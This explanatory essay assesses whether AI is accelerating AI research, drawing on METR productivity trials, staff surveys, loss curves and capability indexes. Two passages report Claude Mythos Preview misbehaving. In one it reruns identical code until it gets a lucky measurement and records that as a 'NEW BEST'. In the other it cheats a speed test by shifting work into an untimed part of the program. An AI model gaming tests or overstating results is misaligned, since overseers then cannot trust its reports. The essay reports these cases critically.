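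The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a 39 percent cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

These programmers were unusually hard for AI to help. They knew their projects very well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that AI may be useful in many other settings and that later models might speed up even these programmers.

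A job that would have taken the programmers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but felt as if it had taken 80. They therefore overestimated their own speed by about half. This error matters more for interpreting later evidence than the slowdown itself, because most of the larger estimates of AI's benefits also rely on people's own reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results, which METR (2026) published the following February. The last column gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

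| Trial | Programmers | Time needed when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Returning programmers worked about 1.2 times as fast with AI and new ones barely faster, according to the central estimates. But both ranges include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of their tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

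Leaving jobs that AI would help with out of the trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time needed for one job in three and makes no difference to the others. If all the jobs would take equally long without AI, it saves 17 percent of the total time. If programmers leave out half of the jobs that AI would help with, the trial will show a saving of only 10 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it cannot tell by how much.

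A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6 percent across all the jobs and 12 percent on those where the programmers had expected AI to help most. Programmers can apparently tell to some extent which jobs will benefit, so the missing jobs probably included some of the best ones for AI. Even so, a 12 percent gain is far below a fourfold one, and only much larger gains on the missing jobs, or much better AI since then, could close the gap.

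### Value and speed

An accurate measurement of how much faster AI makes a task can still exaggerate how much AI helps the research. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display. The display would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project, so without AI the researcher might never have built it.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked them how much more value they produced with AI, using three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer to a question about speed was 3 times.

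The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the programmers in the trial had also believed that AI was speeding them up. Respondents expected the figure to rise from 2 in March 2026 to 2.5 a year later.

METR gives several reasons to suspect that the answers are too high. Its own employees, most of whom presumably knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

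### What Anthropic's staff report

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work like the unnecessary data display. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat smaller, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

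If the staff overestimated their speed by as much as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times. The two errors need not be equal, but a fairly ordinary mistake could change the estimate considerably.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its wording, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

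In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because promising ideas still need large experiments. The company gave a similar estimate in an August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

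The system card also describes a mistake of the kind that people still have to catch. While working to make a program run faster, Mythos Preview stopped finding real improvements, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one of them as a "NEW BEST". In a separate survey, only one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

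### Whether AI can choose the next step

Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which its staff consider the main advantage people still have. It used real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

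Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Anthropic's best model from five months earlier. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researchers did badly, so this does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

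If researchers went wrong at one decision in five, the model would make the better choice at about 29 percent of all decisions. It could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise a good suggestion. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone because both models were tested on the same difficult decisions.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development by September 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, because companies tend to hand over the easiest projects first.

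### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI than about how much they gain from it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 days of AI agent work (counting eight hours of running time as a day) for each day of human work in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000 worth.

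These figures measure what goes into the research, as does the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding. An agent that runs for eight hours might do a week of human work or produce nothing useful. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these figures.

It also reports that agents became better in the first half of 2026 at the tasks researchers gave them. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful attempts. Planning still accounted for very little of the agents' work. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal.

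Perhaps the most convincing sign of a speedup is that OpenAI's researchers have been asking one another for technical help less often. One team stopped holding regular help sessions because so few people came. Unlike survey answers, this evidence doesn't depend on people guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. It shows that agents have taken over a particular job that used to slow researchers down, but not how much research has sped up as a result.

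### Improvements that AI found itself

AI could also contribute by making discoveries of its own. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A strong model scored zero if it did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

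The agents did much more than follow instructions, because they designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The problem was also ideal for AI because the agents could check every idea against a score.

In another test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that these figures don't measure a speedup of real training, because they depend heavily on how much the original code could be improved. Anthropic excluded the attempts in which Mythos Preview cheated by moving the calculations to a part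 of the program that the test didn't time.

Savings in software that a company already uses are usually much smaller. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to write many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It made an important component of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so the component must have accounted for about 5 percent of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign work to Google's computers, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide.

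A 1 percent gain is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it contributes little to a loop in which researchers have been making algorithms several times as efficient each year. METR's comparison of human and AI spending on the GPT-2 speed contest also suggests that AI's contribution is small, since the agents soon ran out of improvements they could find.

Claims that AI has made a major research contribution also need checking. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, several of them reported that it had made one on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

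### Why code volume overstates research speed

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's new code in May 2026. The figure had risen to 90 percent by the company's later filing for its share sale, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). A typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, put the increase at more than 45 times for the third quarter.

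In August, Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research. If research had sped up as much as coding, it would have become more than five times as fast between the previous quarter and that one. The company calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

One reason is that the same work can take more or less code. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may write longer programs that do the same thing, or lead people to split one change into several. They avoided this problem by having programmers define each job before the coin toss and then measuring how long the job took.

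Some of the extra code also comes from work that people would otherwise have skipped, like the interactive data display. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so AI did not save Anthropic four years of research.

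Writing code is only one step in research. Someone also has to decide what to build, check the code, run the experiment and work out what the result means. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review new code as fast as Claude can produce it.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

A simple calculation, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on work that AI can speed up fourfold. That half now takes 12.5 days and the other half still takes 50, for a total of 62.5 days. The project therefore goes 100 ÷ 62.5, or 1.6 times as fast. In general:

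overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share of work AI speeds up ÷ its speedup on that work + share that stays the same)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

When AI helps with half of the work, doing that half ten times as fast instead of four times as fast speeds up the whole job only a little more. Finding other parts of the job that AI can help with is more useful.

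The same numbers help explain why people report such large gains. Suppose a researcher still spends half of each week on work that AI makes four times as fast, and so does four times as much of it. Without AI, that work would have taken two weeks and the rest of the week's work half a week, or 2.5 weeks in all. The researcher can truthfully report working 2.5 times as fast. But if the research needs both kinds of work in their original proportions, it can go only 1.6 times as fast.

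Staff time is not the only input either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an organisation that studies AI safety, examines what the poll would mean if AI helped as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research assumes that the pace of improvement in algorithms depends on both labour and compute for experiments:

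pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour becomes four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research also assumes that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, which makes total progress about 1.75 times as fast.

But Redwood Research doubts that the gain was close to fourfold. Its low-confidence best guess is that AI helped Anthropic as much as making its staff work 1.55 times as fast would have. By the same formula, that would make AI progress only about 18 percent faster. Redwood also thinks that employees who had considered the question carefully would choose a number closer to 1.5 than 4.

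Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster labour would speed up progress. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it had measured. Redwood Research thinks a little over fivefold would be enough if the gain applied to everything employees do. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Redwood Research's formula gives the same result if the exponent on labour is 0.3 instead of 0.55, a value it considers somewhat plausible. With an exponent of 0.7, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. The trials and surveys cannot settle the disagreement because they measure how fast people work, not how much progress depends on that speed.

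A smaller gain would also weaken the case for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure when they estimated that AI's feedback loop was still below the threshold. Replacing that figure with 1.55, with all else equal, would put the loop further below the threshold. Current AI would then be much like the gradualists' better lathe, which helps its makers work faster without changing how they work. But the loop's strength depends on how much the gain rises with each new model rather than on its current size, and no company has published the same carefully worded survey for several models in a row.

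## Whether AI progress itself has accelerated

If AI is making AI research much faster, new models should be improving faster than before. A speedup alone would not prove that AI caused it, because AI companies have also been adding staff, chips and data. But the rate of improvement is a useful check on surveys, because it depends on how good the models are and not on how productive their developers feel.

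The available measures give different estimates of how much AI progress has accelerated. Since early 2026, text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved about seven times as fast as before. Over roughly the same period, an index combining many tests of ability has risen only about 1.6 times as fast as its earlier trend.

### Predicting the next token

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of text, and developers track its progress by its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. They calculate this by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 and 60 percent gives 0.51, so a lower loss means better predictions.

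AI companies rarely publish these loss figures, which help competitors judge a company's progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that companies would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI had tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

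*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would reach 51 percent after a year at the earlier rate and 58 percent after a year at the later rate.

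By these lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop of the same size requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor than the last. A company whose computing power grows at a steady rate should therefore see loss fall more and more slowly.

### Why loss might have fallen faster

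Part of the contrast comes from how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 in this respect, though it came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could already lower loss by training a bigger model, but for a long time it did not build on this.

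A LessWrong user, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that this history may explain the whole break. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. That let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use its accumulated computing power for several larger training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI with the break should first rule out this explanation.

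A rough calculation shows that progress could have sped up after a stall without any AI helping with the research. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, effective compute, which combines the two, grows 12-fold. Suppose that loss falls by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. If a company's effective compute grew by only 43 percent a year during a stall and then returned to the usual 12-fold growth, its loss would start to fall seven times as fast.

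OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train each model, so nobody outside the company can check this. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would help separate better methods from larger training runs. Hiring is a weaker explanation. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies were growing two- to threefold a year well before 2026, and steady growth does not explain a sudden break in the trend unless much of the work produced results at once.

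Better data could also have had a large effect. Patel and Han found that data had contributed more than model design in small experiments. They chose not to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's comparison has the weakness they avoided. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, its models would predict code better without necessarily improving as much at anything else.

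A change in measurement could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for it. If the new tokenizer divided the same text into 2 percent fewer, longer tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss per token of 0.51 instead of 0.50, which would hide almost half a year of progress at the earlier rate. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. A small test set makes the scores noisier, but the noise would have to favour nearly all the recent models to produce the whole change.

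AI may still have contributed, since OpenAI's researchers were using agents more and more during the same months. But Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. That he places this burst in the future suggests that discoveries by AI don't explain most of the drop in 2026.

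### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. As an example of how much this stage can matter, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

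OpenAI's models were therefore improving quickly during the years when loss barely moved. The sevenfold figure compares a period when OpenAI's progress came from outside pretraining with one when its pretraining improved a lot. It is good evidence that pretraining progress sped up at OpenAI, but a poor guide to how much AI progress overall accelerated.

OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, while two indexes of finished models' abilities did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, two models with the same loss could differ greatly in ability because one gains more from writing out a long chain of reasoning. METR published the idea as a hypothesis in an informal research note.

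AI research could also keep accelerating after loss stops falling. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think later training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

### The trend across many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reflects every stage of training, because it combines the scores of finished models on many tests. The table lists some of the models that set new records on the index. The scores up to March 2026 come from Epoch AI's trend data, and the last score comes from its newsletter of 11 November.

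| Model | Date | ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 23 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. At that rate, the record would have risen from 158.6 in March to about 168 in November, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend. Another company's model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly matched Fable 5.2 the same month, which makes it less likely that the result was a fluke.

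Eight months is a short time to establish a new trend. The pace varies a lot between rows, and the individual scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.3 Codex is 153.7 to 159.7. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

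The index had also accelerated before AI agents were of much use to researchers. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Companies had begun using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, so the causes are hard to separate. One measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions. A faster rise on an index can therefore partly reflect which abilities companies chose to train.

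That earlier speedup bears on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, mostly because of AI assistance. In a late 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast, so each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not have the same cause, large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year later.

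This objection is serious because it explains both breaks with one cause that developers know to be powerful. But it does not rule out METR's explanation, because Anthropic's researchers had useful agents by late 2025 and both causes could have been at work.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with different trend lines. METR's line rises by 29 points a year on a version of the ECI. dprkay found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. A company can produce a jump by training an unusually large model, so the jump would not be good evidence of a feedback loop. The steeper slope would be better evidence, but it is estimated from very few models.

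In a self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement would speed up the next, so the slope would keep getting steeper rather than change only once. A single lasting increase in slope could come from a new training method or faster growth in spending, after which progress would continue at a higher but steady rate.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI's contribution is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three numbers:

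returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability

Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. Returns to research are taken to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The effect of efficiency on capability is estimated from studies of how the ECI rises with training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equal multiple of compute. The estimate is 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

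The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Each ECI point would have to raise research effort by 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15 percent. Equivalently, if doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort.

To estimate the actual effect, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The ECI had risen by about 16 points since the launch of coding agents, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 percent (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). At that rate, a 4.5-point gain would raise research effort by 48 percent instead of doubling it, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. To meet the threshold, the 16-point rise would have had to make staff about 12 times as productive.

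Two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration in a note for METR "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### How easily the result changes

Only the first row of this table follows the published calculation. The others are new calculations that change one or two of its inputs.

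| Assumptions | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Gain needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 8.7% | 15.4% |
| Staff are 2.7 times as productive, not 4 | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| Staff provide only a third of research effort | 2.9% | 15.4% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold, staff 2.7 times as productive | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold, research effort grows 5-fold a year | 8.7% | 10.8% |

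The fourfold figure is probably too high. The table's figure of 2.7 allows for an overestimate like the one in METR's first trial, and the true figure may not be much lower. In an argument listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A factor of 2 would give a gain of 4.3 percent per point.

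The calculation also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in total research effort, although effort includes compute for experiments. If staff provide a third of the effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by about 1.6.

The result reverses if algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and nothing else changes. But that combination is hard to reconcile with the ECI's trend. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, a 10-fold gain would add 15 points a year before counting any growth in training compute, and the record was rising by only 14 points a year. With the original threefold figure and fourfold growth in compute, the predicted rise is about 16 points a year, which is much closer to the trend than the 10-fold figure gives once compute growth is included.

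The 10-fold estimate could still be right if training compute had almost stopped growing. If compute instead grew fourfold a year, efficiency's effect on the index must have been about 3.8 instead of 6.5 to match the trend. The threshold would then be about 13 percent, and the loop would again be too weak. So the result depends partly on how much compute went into recent models, which companies have mostly kept secret since 2024.

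An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled staff productivity and the last 4 doubled it again. The average would still be 9 percent a point, but the gain over the last 4 would be 17 percent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect has been growing recently. The published average is therefore better evidence about the past two years or so than about the newest models.

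They also suggest a way to estimate the effect without asking staff how productive they feel. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference compute implies that each additional ECI point is equivalent to running 16 to 35 percent more copies of an AI researcher. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the research budget goes to running AI. If that share is 10 percent, each point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent. For each point to raise research effort by 15 percent, running AI would have to take up at least half of the budget.

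No company has published that share. The study is also old, and Cunningham and colleagues combined it with separate research on different tasks and models, so the figures are rough. They still show how the loop could strengthen even if new models improved no faster, because the same gain in capability has a larger effect as a company spends more of its research budget on AI labour.

### Forecasts that rely on this evidence

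Before most of this evidence existed, forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In METR's 2025 pilot study, experts put the chance at 20 percent, and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records, at 8 percent.

Some forecasters have since come to expect AI to take over AI research sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

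Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. The update appeared 12 days before OpenAI's loss figures, so doubts about those figures do not affect it. nostalgebraist's objection could matter much more. If a company's models improved faster mainly because it had started large-scale training in reasoning, the faster improvement is weak evidence of how well AI does research.

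Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

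AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence that it can make important discoveries, and calibrations based on staff surveys don't capture that. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation. A new training method may look promising but fail in a large training run, so an AI that is as good at AI research as it is at mathematics would still need compute for experiments to find out which of its ideas work.
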